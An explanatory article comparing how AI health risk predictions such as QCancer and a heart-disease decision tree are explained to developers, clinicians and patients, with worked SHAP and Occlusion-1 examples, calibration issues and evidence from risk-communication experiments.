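# Explaining AI health predictions to patients, compared with explaining them to developers and clinicians

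## What developers, clinicians and patients each need explained

In medicine, a prediction model is a formula or AI system that uses facts about a person to estimate the probability of a health outcome. The most familiar examples are for heart disease. Britain's National Health Service has an online calculator, QRISK, that anyone can use. A person enters their age, sex, smoking habits, blood pressure, cholesterol and some other details, and QRISK estimates their chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years.

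Suppose a model gives a patient a 12% risk of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. This means that of 100 people who gave the same answers, about 12 should have one in that time and about 88 should not. No one can tell from the figure which group this patient will be in. The figure is also only reliable if the model is well calibrated, meaning that among people who get a 12% prediction, about 12 in 100 go on to have a heart attack or stroke. A model can rank people well by risk and still give everyone a figure that is twice as high as it should be.

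The older calculators are formulas whose weights a reader can look up. Many newer models are neural networks or collections of hundreds of decision trees, and nobody can tell why they made a prediction just by reading them. Explainable AI (XAI) methods are meant to show people why a model gave its output. The most common kind in healthcare is feature attribution, which scores how much each input, such as age or smoking, contributed to one prediction. SHAP, the method that appears most often, averages an input's effect over all combinations of the other inputs. For scans, the usual explanation is a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the image most affected the output. About 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in their practice in late 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*.

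### Three readers of one model

Different people want different things from a model, and this is easiest to see with a small one. In *Linguistically Communicating Uncertainty in Patient-Facing Risk Prediction Models*, Sivaprasad and Reiter (2024) used the records of 2,279 people from the Busselton health study, an Australian population survey, to build a decision tree that predicts who will develop coronary heart disease within ten years. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions (is this person aged 65 to 75? is the cholesterol ratio normal?) that ends in a label, here low risk or high risk. They chose a tree because people can read it without other tools.

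The developer wants to know which patterns the model has learned and where it fails. The tree was 92% accurate on 456 test records, but accuracy counts a missed case and a false alarm as equal mistakes, though a false "low risk" may keep someone away from a doctor they need. If 8 in 100 people develop the disease, a model that called everybody low risk would also be 92% accurate and would miss every case. So the developer looks at the false negative rate, the share of real cases that the model misses, and then at which inputs drive the output. *Risk Prediction of Cardiovascular Events by Exploration of Molecular Data* describes a model that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy by relying on the patients' shoulders, because staff had positioned people in a consistent way for the scan. A heat map that highlights the shoulders is enough to show a developer that the data need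 fixing.

Clinicians need to judge whether the model's output fits what they see in a patient. They can't retrain the model and mostly don't want to. For example, the Busselton tree labels two people low risk based on very different numbers of records. The label is based on 1,519 records for a person under 65, but only 19 for a person between 65 and 75 who has an abnormal cholesterol ratio and drinks less than 68.5 ml of alcohol a day. The model's overall accuracy of 92% doesn't distinguish the two cases. Sivaprasad and Reiter convert the difference into p-values and treat a value of zero as full confidence, which is looser than a statistician would allow, but the record counts are enough to show the difference. A doctor who knew that the second label was based on 19 records would have good reason to rely on the examination instead.

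Clinicians want to understand the tool as a whole as well as the reasons for single outputs. In a laboratory study that *Help Me Help the AI* (2022) summarises, those who tried a prototype for cancer diagnosis also asked about its abilities, its limits and what its designers had built it to do. Clinicians are also short of time. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* describes a waterfall plot, the standard chart of SHAP scores, as informative to a data scientist but hard to interpret for a clinician who is anaesthetising a patient. Clinicians also differ from one another. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) compares a senior cardiologist with an overburdened resident, who may differ in how much they trust automation and how long they have to look at an explanation.

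A patient wants to know what the number means, whether it applies to them and what to do about it. The usual explanation would follow the path through the tree and say that the result is low risk because you are not between 65 and 75, your cholesterol ratio is normal and you drink less than 68.5 ml a day. This is correct, but it leaves out how to change the prediction and, more importantly for Sivaprasad and Reiter, the conditions under which the model does not hold. Someone whose father died of a heart attack will want to know whether that counts. The model cannot take it into account because the Busselton data contain no genetic information, but the patient would not learn this from the path. Body mass index is in the data, but the tree doesn't use it, and a patient who worries about their weight may take its absence from the explanation as reassurance.

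An explanation is probably most likely to mislead a patient who asks "What should I do?", because it seems to contain the answer. Liao and Varshney's *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) includes, among the questions people ask of an AI system, what they would have to change to get a different prediction. With a decision tree, you can find out by altering an input until the path ends at another label. But the tree records only which facts went together with heart disease in one group of people, not what caused it, so altering an input can change the prediction without helping the heart. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI players advised to see explainability as 'tailored interpretability'* reports that Mihaela van der Schaar, who works on machine learning for medicine at Cambridge, said in a keynote that a patient wants to know how to get well soon. An attribution score doesn't help with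 that unless someone adds medical knowledge.

Dividing the audience into developers, clinicians and patients is a simplification. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a case study of a system for classifying COVID-19 patients for intensive care, found that the development team, medical experts, decision makers and a wider audience had different needs. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) adds administrators and regulators, and identifies a separate need among people affected by a decision, which is to contest it or seek recourse.

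Patients may also get their explanation through a clinician. In *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools* (2025), developers saw clinicians as gatekeepers who would learn the tool's logic and convey it to patients. They wanted quick summaries for patients and busy doctors, and fuller detail for complex cases. That plan works if patients need a shorter version of what the clinician needs, but a summary of the clinician's explanation won't answer a different question, such as whether the prediction applies to them given their father's medical history.

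### Two fields that grew up apart

Most research on explaining what a number means comes from risk communication rather than XAI. Risk communication, which grew out of psychology and medicine, is the study and practice of telling people about chances of harm or benefit so that they can understand and use them. Its researchers compare ways of presenting the same number, such as 12%, 12 in 100, or an icon array, which is a grid of icons, often 100, coloured to show how many people are affected. They distinguish absolute risk, the chance itself, from relative risk, which compares two chances, because "your risk doubles" can describe a move from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. They also measure people's numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, and their graph literacy, the ability to read information from charts. They have mostly taken the number as given and not studied how a model arrived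 at it.

Explainable AI (XAI) came out of computer science. Liao and Varshney observe that its algorithms were often developed without a particular use in mind, or primarily to help developers and AI researchers inspect models. In *Graph AI in Medicine*, Johnson, Li and colleagues (2023) add that mathematical explanations, such as attribution scores, often presuppose some knowledge of the prediction model. Medical applications have inherited both these tools and their technical audience. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies in which people evaluated AI explanations for health, 58 of which used feature attribution. Of the 82 studies, 44 appeared in computer science venues, 31 in interdisciplinary venues and seven in healthcare journals.

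### The claim that patients need something more

Sivaprasad and Reiter, computer scientists at the University of Aberdeen, argued in January 2024 that explainable AI (XAI) methods made for developers and domain experts lack what patients need. A tool that patients use directly needs extra work on putting the explanation into natural language, presenting it, and testing whether people understand it.

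The reason they give is that readers differ in what they already know. Health professionals have some training in scientific communication, can interpret probabilities and graphs, and know the medicine behind the number. Anyone writing for the public can't assume any of this. They cite studies in which people's understanding of risk varied with age and their ability to read graphs varied with education. They also note that a patient's mental model, meaning their own picture of what causes an outcome and how a tool predicts it, may be partial, absent or wrong. Similarly, Ankolekar (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, notes that between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information.

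This argument rests on a worked example, and Sivaprasad and Reiter say that no patient or medical professional had assessed the heart-disease explanations. (They planned to recruit patients for a study of an IVF calculator.) The argument still needs testing, and it could be wrong. Doctors may read probabilities and charts less well than it assumes. In that case, the important difference is between people with and without statistical training, and many doctors, like their patients, lack that training. Skill may also be the smaller part of the patient's difficulty. An engineer with a family history of heart disease can read the charts, but the path through the Busselton tree would still leave their main question unanswered. Plainer language wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the model's limits.

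Few studies have tested explanations with patients. Of the 82 studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 75 recruited people with formal medical knowledge, including medical students and residents, and only three examined how people who had experienced a particular condition dealt with explanations. The reviewers excluded 18 other studies because the participants lacked relevant knowledge for the task (non-medical people judging breast cancer predictions, for instance) and 19 more because the researchers had simulated the AI. There are therefore more experiments with lay people than the review suggests. However, many studies that refer to "patients" recruited lay volunteers, meaning people without medical training, rather than people whose own health was at issue.

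*Clinical XAI* (Mesinovic and Zhu, 2026), a tutorial from the University of Oxford, classifies 97 studies from 2019 to 2024 by five kinds of assessment: alignment with medical knowledge, expert review, impact on decisions, integration into workflow, and patient-facing assessment. Its abstract reports that only a minority of the studies involved clinicians in validation, but gives no count for patients. Its recommended standard also leaves out patient-facing assessment. The minimum is alignment with medical knowledge and expert review, followed by effects on decisions (accuracy, time and confidence), then usage and outcomes in the clinic. An older survey, *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023), scored papers on clinical validation, quantitative evaluation and open access, but had no column for patients. Clinical evaluation was also uneven, with explanations evaluated clinically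 in 14 of the 17 imaging papers it lists but only 7 of the 34 on clinical text.

### Three measures of whether an explanation worked

Most of the papers that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe measure understanding, trust or performance, but these terms don't distinguish some things that matter a good deal for patients. Felt understanding is how well people say they understand, measured on a rating scale. Tested comprehension is how many questions about the material they answer correctly, such as "How many people in 100 with the same result would have a heart attack?" Deference, also called automation bias, is following an AI's advice whether it is right or wrong. Researchers have to include some wrong predictions to detect it, because a person who follows good advice may have weighed it or simply obeyed.

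People can feel they understand an explanation without learning what they needed to know. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) calls the human bar for a good explanation "shockingly low", and a tidy reason can be enough to satisfy people. The path through the Busselton tree is easy to read, so a patient might well give it top marks. But if asked whether drinking less would lower their risk, the same patient may say yes because of the tree, which cannot support that answer. A person can also understand a model better and feel less sure, for example after learning that it ignores family history.

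Ankolekar describes a study in which incorrect AI suggestions pulled radiologists reading mammograms toward an incorrect diagnosis, regardless of their experience. Transparent models do not reliably solve this problem. *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* reports research in which a simple, transparent model left people less able to notice when it had made a sizable mistake, seemingly because the amount of detail overloaded them. Patients are worse placed than radiologists to catch an error, since most have no independent way to check a prediction except to ask a doctor. If that doctor has already deferred to the AI, Ankolekar points out, their explanation may reflect the AI's conclusion rather than a separate clinical assessment.

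## One cancer prediction explained in four ways

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compares explanations of cancer predictions using short descriptions of fictitious patients who see a GP with symptoms that could mean cancer. One of them, Joyce Acorn, is 65, smokes 20 cigarettes a day and has a body mass index (BMI) of 30.64. She has had indigestion for a month, finds it increasingly hard to swallow and has lost her appetite. QCancer, a set of prediction models that British GPs use, estimates her risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer (cancer of the stomach or gullet) at 31.90%.

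That figure is the chance that Joyce has the cancer now and nobody has found it yet. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland, who developed QCancer and have since built successors to it, explain in *Development and external validation of prediction algorithms* (2025) that a model can learn about undiagnosed cancer by counting a diagnosis within the next two years as a sign that the cancer was already there. *Development and validation of a novel risk prediction algorithm* (Hippisley-Cox, Mei and colleagues, 2023) instead estimates the risk of oesophageal cancer over ten years. A patient who reads only "risk: 31.90%" can't tell which kind of risk this is.

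The gastro-oesophageal prediction uses 15 inputs. To explain it, Rago and colleagues compare Joyce with a baseline patient, a healthy woman of 40 with a BMI of 25 who doesn't smoke and has none of the symptoms or conditions among the inputs. Joyce differs from her in six ways: age, BMI, smoking, indigestion, difficulty swallowing and loss of appetite. SHAP and Occlusion-1 both score those six differences, but their scores are very different.

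### SHAP scores

Suppose you want to know how much difficulty swallowing adds to the prediction. You could take a patient without it, switch it on and see how far the figure moves. But the answer depends on the rest of the patient, because the symptom may add little for a healthy 40-year-old and a great deal for a heavy smoker of 65. SHAP deals with this by measuring the move for every combination of the other inputs and taking a weighted average:

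score(i) = Σ w(S) × ( f(S + i) − f(S) ), where w(S) = |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

Here i is the input to score and S is any set of the other inputs. f(S) is the prediction for an imaginary person who has the patient's values for the inputs in S and the baseline values for everything else, and f(S + i) is the prediction after input i also takes the patient's value. M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every possible S. The weights have the same effect as switching the inputs from baseline to patient one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the moves. (The formula in Rago and colleagues' paper lacks the brackets round the difference, and its weights work only if S leaves out input i, as it does here.)

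A model with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. These predictions are invented:

| Difficulty swallowing | Heavy smoking | Predicted risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 1% |
| yes | no | 9% |
| no | yes | 2% |
| yes | yes | 20% |

Suppose a patient smokes and has difficulty swallowing. Difficulty swallowing adds 8 percentage points to the prediction if it is included first (from 1% to 9%) and 18 points if smoking is already included (from 2% to 20%). With two inputs, each weight is one half, so its SHAP score is 13 points. Smoking adds 1 point or 11 points, so it scores 6. The two scores add up to 19 points, the gap between the baseline's 1% and the patient's 20%. SHAP scores add up to the whole gap for any number of inputs, with nothing counted twice, which is a large part of SHAP's appeal to developers.

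Setting each of six inputs to either Joyce's value or the baseline's gives 64 imaginary women, and each input's score averages 32 comparisons between them. One of these women is 40, eats well and smokes heavily. Another has all of Joyce's symptoms but is 25 years younger. In the resulting chart, difficulty swallowing has the largest score, and BMI is the only input that lowers the risk.

Rago and colleagues wrote a plain-text version of Occlusion-1 but not of SHAP. They argue that most people would not understand the game theory behind SHAP (it adapts a rule for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it), and that a simplified text could misrepresent the method and make the comparison unfair. In the caption to their chart, they could describe each percentage only as an "indicative importance", aggregated over various combinations of the other values.

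SHAP values are hard to put into words. A faithful sentence for the invented example would be "Averaged over the case where you smoke and the case where you don't, difficulty swallowing adds 13 points to your predicted risk." That is just about readable, but Joyce's version would have to average over 32 cases with unequal weights, nearly all of which don't describe her. A shorter sentence would be "Of the 19 points between you and a healthy woman, difficulty swallowing accounts for 13." The arithmetic is right, but a patient would take this to mean that her predicted risk would fall by 13 points without the symptom, when the model would lower it by 18. The decision not to write a text version therefore seems reasonable, though it meant that nobody in their experiments saw SHAP in words.

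### Occlusion-1 scores

Occlusion-1 makes only one comparison for each input. It leaves everything else about the patient as it is, resets that input to the baseline value and reports how far the prediction falls:

score(i) = f(patient) − f(patient with input i at its baseline value)

In the invented example, difficulty swallowing scores 18 (20 minus 2) and smoking scores 11 (20 minus 9). The table gives Joyce's real scores. The last column shows 31.90 minus each score, which is the prediction for a woman who differs from Joyce only in that factor.

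| Joyce's value | Reset to | Score | Predicted risk after the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty swallowing | none | 30.793 | 1.1% |
| Age 65 | 40 | 28.743 | 3.2% |
| Indigestion | none | 22.111 | 9.8% |
| Heavy smoking | non-smoker | 17.675 | 14.2% |
| Loss of appetite | none | 11.287 | 20.6% |
| BMI 30.643 | 25 | −2.164 | 34.1% |

The scores are correct, but they add up to 108.4, more than three times the 31.90% risk they explain. This happens because each row is a separate "what if" that starts again from Joyce as she is. Resetting her swallowing removes nearly all of that risk, and so does resetting her age, but resetting both can't remove 59.5 points. The overlap is so large because the inputs compound one another. If each simply added its own amount, the total could not exceed 31.90.

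The text version lists the scores as sentences, beginning "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793%". Rago and colleagues mean percentage points, as the prediction is 1.1% without the symptom and 31.9% with it. But "increased by 30.793%" is also the normal way to describe a relative rise. Read that way, the sentence implies that Joyce's risk without the symptom would be about 24.4% (31.90 divided by 1.30793). She would then believe that her trouble swallowing had slightly raised an already high risk, although the model's prediction is almost 29 times higher with the symptom than without it.

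The percentages also look like shares of a whole. The first four happen to add up to 99.3, so a patient who checked might well conclude that swallowing makes up 31% of her risk, age 29%, and so on. When Rago and colleagues tested whether people knew what the scores meant, they included this misreading among the wrong answers: "the portion of the predicted risk associated with the feature".

Better wording would remove most of this confusion. "For a woman like you in every other way but with no difficulty swallowing, the model's figure would be 1.1%" can be read only one way, and nobody would try to add its figure to the one on the next line. It also drops the three decimal places, which suggest a precision that no cancer prediction has. SHAP scores can't be worded this way because they don't describe any one imaginary patient.

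### A path through a decision tree

QCancer is a regression formula, so there is no path to follow to Joyce's result. The closest thing to one is the rule doctors use for her symptoms. GPnotebook's *Specialist referral (OGD)*, a reference page for clinicians, advises offering an urgent endoscopy, a camera examination of the gullet and stomach, to anyone with dysphagia (difficulty swallowing). People without dysphagia qualify if they are 55 or over and have weight loss together with upper abdominal pain, reflux or indigestion. Joyce's path has one step, her dysphagia, and this fully explains why her GP should send her for the test, since the rule uses nothing else about her.

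A tree that an algorithm has learned from data gives explanations of the same form, but its steps can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The heart-disease tree that Sivaprasad and Reiter built from the Busselton records is an example. The algorithm, called CART, chooses each question to leave the resulting groups as unmixed as possible. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index, which is how often you would mislabel a person picked at random from that group. When the algorithm stops, it labels each final group, and a new patient receives the label of the group their answers lead to.

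Patients in the two "low risk" groups would read the same label, although one group has 1,519 records and the other has 19. A single extra case of heart disease would raise the observed share by less than a tenth of a percentage point in the larger group, but by more than five points in the smaller one. If nobody in either group had developed the disease, the larger group's records would rule out, with 95% confidence, a true risk above about 0.2%, while the smaller group's would only rule out a risk above about 15%.

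The accuracy of 0.92 describes the whole model, which labelled about 420 of the 456 test records correctly. The 19 records in this group are about 1% of the 1,823 training records, so perhaps five test records reached it. If the tree had been wrong about all five, its overall accuracy would have changed by only about one percentage point. That accuracy mostly reflects how the tree did on the large group, which holds more than four-fifths of the training records.

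Sivaprasad and Reiter use p-values from a chi-square test as a measure of confidence, on a scale where 0 means full confidence and 1 means none. The p-value is 0.0 for the group of 1,519 and 0.03 for the group of 19. But a p-value is the chance of getting data at least this lopsided if there were no real pattern. A value of 0.03 does not mean that the patient's label has a 3% chance of being wrong.

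Suppose 1,500 records reach the label "low risk" and 300 of those people developed heart disease. A test against an even split gives a p-value of practically zero, because luck would almost never produce 1,200 against 300. On Sivaprasad and Reiter's scale the model is then fully confident, although the label is wrong for one patient in five. A p-value shrinks as records accumulate, even if the share of wrong labels stays the same. It also makes the two real groups look alike, because 0.0 and 0.03 are both below the conventional cut-off of 0.05, though one group is 80 times the size of the other. Sivaprasad and Reiter suggest turning accuracy and confidence into words for patients, with "possibly" for models that are less than 90% accurate, but they have not yet tested the wording. If the words are based on the p-value, they will have the same fault. Telling the patient "this is based on 19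 people" would be simpler and more accurate.

A label also leaves out the size of the risk. Trees usually give each group the label that most of its records have, unless the developer tells the algorithm to treat missed cases as more serious. Without that adjustment, a tree that put Joyce in a group where 32 in 100 people had cancer would label her low risk, because the other 68 did not have it.

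### A chance out of 100

Put as a chance out of 100, Joyce's result is that about 32 of every 100 people like her have gastro-oesophageal cancer and about 68 do not. This explains what the number means and leaves out how the model arrived at it. The US National Cancer Institute uses the same form of words for patients. Reynolds, in *How Breast Cancer Risk Assessment Tools Work*, quotes a statistician there who explains a 5% risk of breast cancer as 5 out of 100 women with the same risk factors. (How well people understand such formats is a matter for experiments.)

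Joyce can't tell from the sentence whether 32 is a lot. She probably doesn't have cancer, and she might reasonably go home relieved. But British GPs follow *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline from NICE, which issues clinical guidance for the health service in England. It generally recommends referral or urgent tests when at least 3% of people with a given set of symptoms turn out to have cancer, and Joyce's figure is more than ten times that.

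NICE explains that its earlier guideline used a range of percentages, few of them below 5%, and that the group revising it wanted a lower figure so that doctors would find more cancers early. The group set the referral threshold at 3% after considering the financial cost and clinical drawbacks of the extra referrals. In its reply to comments on the guideline, NICE calls the figure a consensus and a pragmatic approach. Of every 100 people referred with a risk of exactly 3%, 97 don't have cancer. A patient needs to hear this along with the threshold, because "above the referral threshold" can sound like a diagnosis.

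A result below the threshold doesn't rule out cancer either. When Hippisley-Cox and Coupland applied QCancer to the records of women in England, it gave a risk of 3% or more to 14,582 of the 22,105 who had some form of cancer, so about a third were below the threshold.

"32 out of 100" is only true if the model is well calibrated. Researchers check this by grouping people with similar predictions and counting the diagnoses in each group. In Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's English data, QCancer tended to predict too little risk for most cancers, with the exceptions of testicular and ovarian cancer, so the true figure for people like Joyce may be higher than 32. Their new models were well calibrated in England but predicted too much risk in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. They think this is probably because the data from those nations lacked linked hospital records and so missed some cancers.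 If so, the models may be well calibrated there, and the count of diagnoses is too low. Either way, a model that is well calibrated on one set of records can't be assumed to be well calibrated on another.

For QCancer, people "like Joyce" are those with the same values for its 15 inputs, which do not include alcohol. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people share Joyce's values and 32 of them have the cancer. Fifty of the 100 drink heavily, and 22 of those have the cancer, compared with 10 of the other 50. The figure of 32% is perfectly calibrated for the whole group, but it is too low for the heavy drinkers, whose chance is 44%, and too high for the others, whose chance is 20%. Dividing the group by family history as well would give different figures again.

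Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, discusses it in a debate about fairness, where some authors hold that a score "means the same thing" for everyone if it is calibrated within each group, such as each race or sex. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated within all of them. For any imperfect model, the people it got wrong form a group in which it is badly calibrated. So good calibration among women doesn't settle what a score means for a particular woman, who also belongs to other groups, such as smokers or Londoners.

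Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, conclude that truly individual risks don't exist, because a person belongs to an unlimited number of subgroups. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not a problem. It treats a probability as what a model predicts from a particular description of a case, so two descriptions can give two probabilities without paradox. This may well be right as philosophy, but Joyce would still need to know which description the model used. "People like you" doesn't tell her, while "women of your age, weight and smoking habits who have the same symptoms" comes closer.

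### What the explanations leave out

None of the explanations of Joyce's 31.90% shows how uncertain that figure is. Barreñada and colleagues studied how much one patient's figure depends on modelling choices she never sees. They used data on women with ovarian tumours, set aside 100 real patients and trained models to estimate the chance that each one's tumour was malignant. They did this in 594 ways, changing the type of model, how they measured the tumours and handled missing data, and whether the training patients came from Leuven, Rome or Malmö. Repeating each version on 100 random samples produced 59,400 models.

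When only the sample of 10,000 training records changed, the middle 95% of a patient's estimates typically fell within a range of 4 percentage points. When everything varied, the average range was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. More data barely narrowed this range. Yet the models were on average about equally good at ranking patients with malignant tumours above the rest. With a 10% threshold for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a given patient.

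The 594 versions include some that the team would not have chosen, so the range among the most careful models is probably narrower than 39 points. In this study, 37% of the tumours were malignant, and the ranges would be smaller for a rarer disease. But every model used the same six predictors, and letting the team choose others would have produced more variety. Barreñada and colleagues think doctors can still use prediction models, because a model can improve decisions across a population without giving trustworthy figures for individuals. They also think doctors should discuss the uncertainty with patients.

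Something similar happens when developers replace one version of a model with another. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland compared QCancer with one of its successors on about 1.28 million women. The new model moved 87,446 of them from below the 3% threshold to above it, and 3,736 the other way, though nothing in their health had changed. SHAP or Occlusion-1 would have given each of these women reasons for her result under either model, but would not have shown her that another reasonable model put her on the other side of the threshold.

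The explanations also don't separate causes from signs. If Joyce has a tumour, the tumour is making it hard to swallow, so "Difficulty swallowing increased this risk" reverses cause and effect. The symptom raises the estimate because it is a possible sign of cancer. If medicine relieved her indigestion, the model would lower her figure from 31.9% to 9.8%, even though any cancer would remain.

Smoking is a known cause of these cancers and Joyce could quit, but even here the score is misleading because it compares her with a non-smoker. Quitting would make her an ex-smoker, which is a separate category in Rago and colleagues' online form, *QCancer Explanation (Female)*. Her figure would therefore not be the 14.2% in the table. Quitting would be good for her, but QCancer estimates the chance that she already has a cancer, which quitting wouldn't remove.

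BMI may be the most confusing of the six. Joyce's is in the obese range, and the explanation shows it in green as lowering her risk by 2.164%. Hippisley-Cox and Coupland also found that a lower BMI went with higher odds of several cancers, probably because cancer makes people lose weight. This link is useful in a model that looks for hidden cancer, but a patient could take the explanation as a reason not to lose weight, even though obesity is a known cause of one common type of gullet cancer.

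Rago and colleagues call the Occlusion-1 scores "actionable" because they show six changes to the input that would alter the output. This is true of the values entered in the form, but changing the same factors in a patient's life may not change her risk. Reynolds's page for patients explains that risk factors predict breast cancer without necessarily causing it, but then suggests that people try entering a lower BMI or no alcohol, in models that include them, to help with lifestyle decisions. The results can guide those decisions only if other research has established that the factor is a cause and how much difference changing it makes. The model can't establish this because it compares different people, not the same person before and after a change.

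Finally, an attribution chart, like the heart-disease tree, doesn't show which factors the model ignores, and the online form makes this harder to notice. The form asks women about three dozen questions because it covers many cancers. Some are about alcohol and family history of gastrointestinal cancer, but neither is among the 15 inputs to the gastro-oesophageal prediction. A woman who had entered her father's stomach cancer would see a list of six factors without it, and would probably conclude that the model had used it and that it made little difference.

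Even a study of a missing factor may not show what that factor means for one patient. Joyce's description includes routine blood samples that a nurse took the week before, but QCancer doesn't use blood tests, apart from a question about anaemia. One of Hippisley-Cox and Coupland's new models adds a full blood count and liver function tests. For gastro-oesophageal cancer in women, its c statistic was 0.891, compared with 0.890 for the version without blood tests. The c statistic measures how well a model ranks people with the disease above people without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, so the blood tests hardly improved the ranking of women overall. Joyce still can't know from this how much her own results would have changed her figure, because models that rank patients equally well can give the same patient very different risks.

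## Experiments on how lay people read probabilities

A doctor could give Joyce's result as 32%, 32 out of 100 or about 1 in 3, or could tell her only that cancer is quite possible. Researchers in risk communication test whether such choices change what people understand, how worried they feel and what they decide. In a typical experiment, they write several versions of a short text about a disease or treatment, changing only how the numbers are presented. They give each person one version at random and ask everyone the same questions.

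The largest collection of these experiments is Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review led by Jessica Ancker of Vanderbilt University. It includes 316 papers and 1,119 findings about probabilities, according to *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025). Every study compared at least two ways of presenting the same health numbers to patients or other lay people. The team left out studies of professionals, so the review can't show whether doctors read probabilities better than patients do. It covers papers published up to 2020.

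### How the review sorted and graded the experiments

Studies that seem similar often measure different things. One team asks people to remember a number, another asks how worrying it is, and both may call the result "understanding". *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* (Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker, 2025) explains that the review team therefore recorded the format, the outcome and the reader's task for every result.

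A task is what a reader has to do with the numbers. In what the team calls a point task, the reader has to make sense of one probability, such as "Your chance of having this cancer is 32%." In a difference task, the reader has to compare two, as when the explanation adds, "Without the difficulty swallowing, the figure would be 1.1%." Readers may also have to weigh several probabilities together, such as those of a drug's benefits and side effects, or follow a risk over time. The team never pooled results from different tasks, because a format that works for one may fail at another.

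One experiment can therefore produce many findings. If researchers compare percentages, icon arrays and bar charts, they have three pairs of formats. If they compare each pair on how well people remember the numbers, whether people can pick out the best treatment and which treatment they would choose, the review records nine findings.

Two reviewers scored the credibility of each finding from 1 to 10, using criteria such as sample size, statistics and the fairness of the comparison. They rated scores of 7 or more as high and 4.5 to 6.5 as moderate, and left lower-scoring findings out of their summary. Then they graded the evidence from each group of similar findings. Evidence is "strong" if several findings agree and at least some have high credibility, "weak" if there is only a single high-credibility finding, and "insufficient" if the findings conflict or are too few. There can also be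 strong evidence that a format makes no difference.

The scores are expert judgements and don't follow a formula. Members of the team had also run many of the experiments, though a third reviewer stepped in where there was a conflict of interest.

Experimenters have measured people's reactions to probabilities about two and a half times as often as their comprehension. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports 218 findings on whether people could find, remember, compare, classify or calculate with single probabilities. *Part 2* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports 466 findings, nearly all on how people felt about a probability, what they meant to do about it, and whether they liked or trusted the format. For differences between probabilities, there are 53 findings on comprehension and 205 on reactions.

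### Formats that make the same risk feel larger

People are more willing to take a treatment when they hear that it halves the risk of a heart attack than when they hear that it lowers the risk from 10% to 5%, though both can describe the same effect. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, report this effect of relative risk in 14 of 17 findings and grade the evidence as strong. People also think the treatment works better when they hear the relative risk. But words like "halves" and "doubles" leave out how large the risk was to begin with.

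*How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reports weak evidence that people are better at picking the more effective of two drugs when they see relative risk reductions, such as "cuts the risk by 25%" and "cuts the risk by 50%". But they are worse at working out how many percentage points a drug would lower their risk by, which is usually what a patient needs to know when deciding whether to take it.

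Writing a probability as "1 in X" also makes it feel larger. People rate "1 in 20" as a bigger risk than "5 in 100" or "5%", or worry about it more, although all three are the same number. Of the 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues collected on this, 16 showed the effect, at least under some conditions, and six did not. People respond to "5%" and "5 in 100" in much the same way, so Joyce would probably find her result equally serious as 32% or 32 out of 100, but "about 1 in 3" might make it seem more serious to her.

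Words make small risks seem larger even more reliably. The European Commission defines the words for drug side effects numerically, so "common" means a chance of between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. In 12 high-credibility findings, people who read the Commission's words thought the side effect likelier, or were more concerned, than people who read the equivalent numbers. Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, had already reached the same conclusion from ten randomised trials. In eight of ten findings, words also had a stronger effect than numbers on what people intended to do. The reviewers give the example that people would be less likely to take a drug with "rare" side effects than one whose side effects affect 0.1% of people.

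Side effects are mostly unlikely, however, and a cancer prediction may not be. Outside the Commission's list, it is harder to predict whether people will overestimate or underestimate a probability. In one experiment, words made low probabilities seem higher and high probabilities seem lower. Even the official definition of "common" is vague, covering a tenfold range, and the Commission's scale has no entry for "likely" or "possible". *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reviews how lay people interpret such terms. This vagueness is a problem for Sivaprasad and Reiter's suggestion of using "possibly" for the output of less accurate models. A patient can't tell whether the word describes the chance of disease or the quality of the model, and would have to guess a number for either.

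Labels such as "normal" and "positive" have a similar effect. In one high-credibility experiment, adding them to test results moved people's sense of their risk further up or down than the number alone did. There is weak evidence that labels help people tell which category their result belongs to, so a developer who adds "high risk" to a 32% prediction is probably making it somewhat clearer but also making patients react more strongly.

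A chart can also make a risk seem larger by leaving out the people who are unaffected, for example by showing a 4% risk as four coloured figures instead of 100 figures with four coloured. Ancker and colleagues grade the evidence for this effect as strong, which seems generous. About half of the ten findings showed no difference, and their own rules reserve "strong" for groups of findings in which a large majority agree. However, the findings that did show the effect had higher credibility, and the evidence is more consistent when people compare two risks. Benda and colleagues report that charts without the unaffected people make the difference between two risks look larger and make people more willing to act on it.

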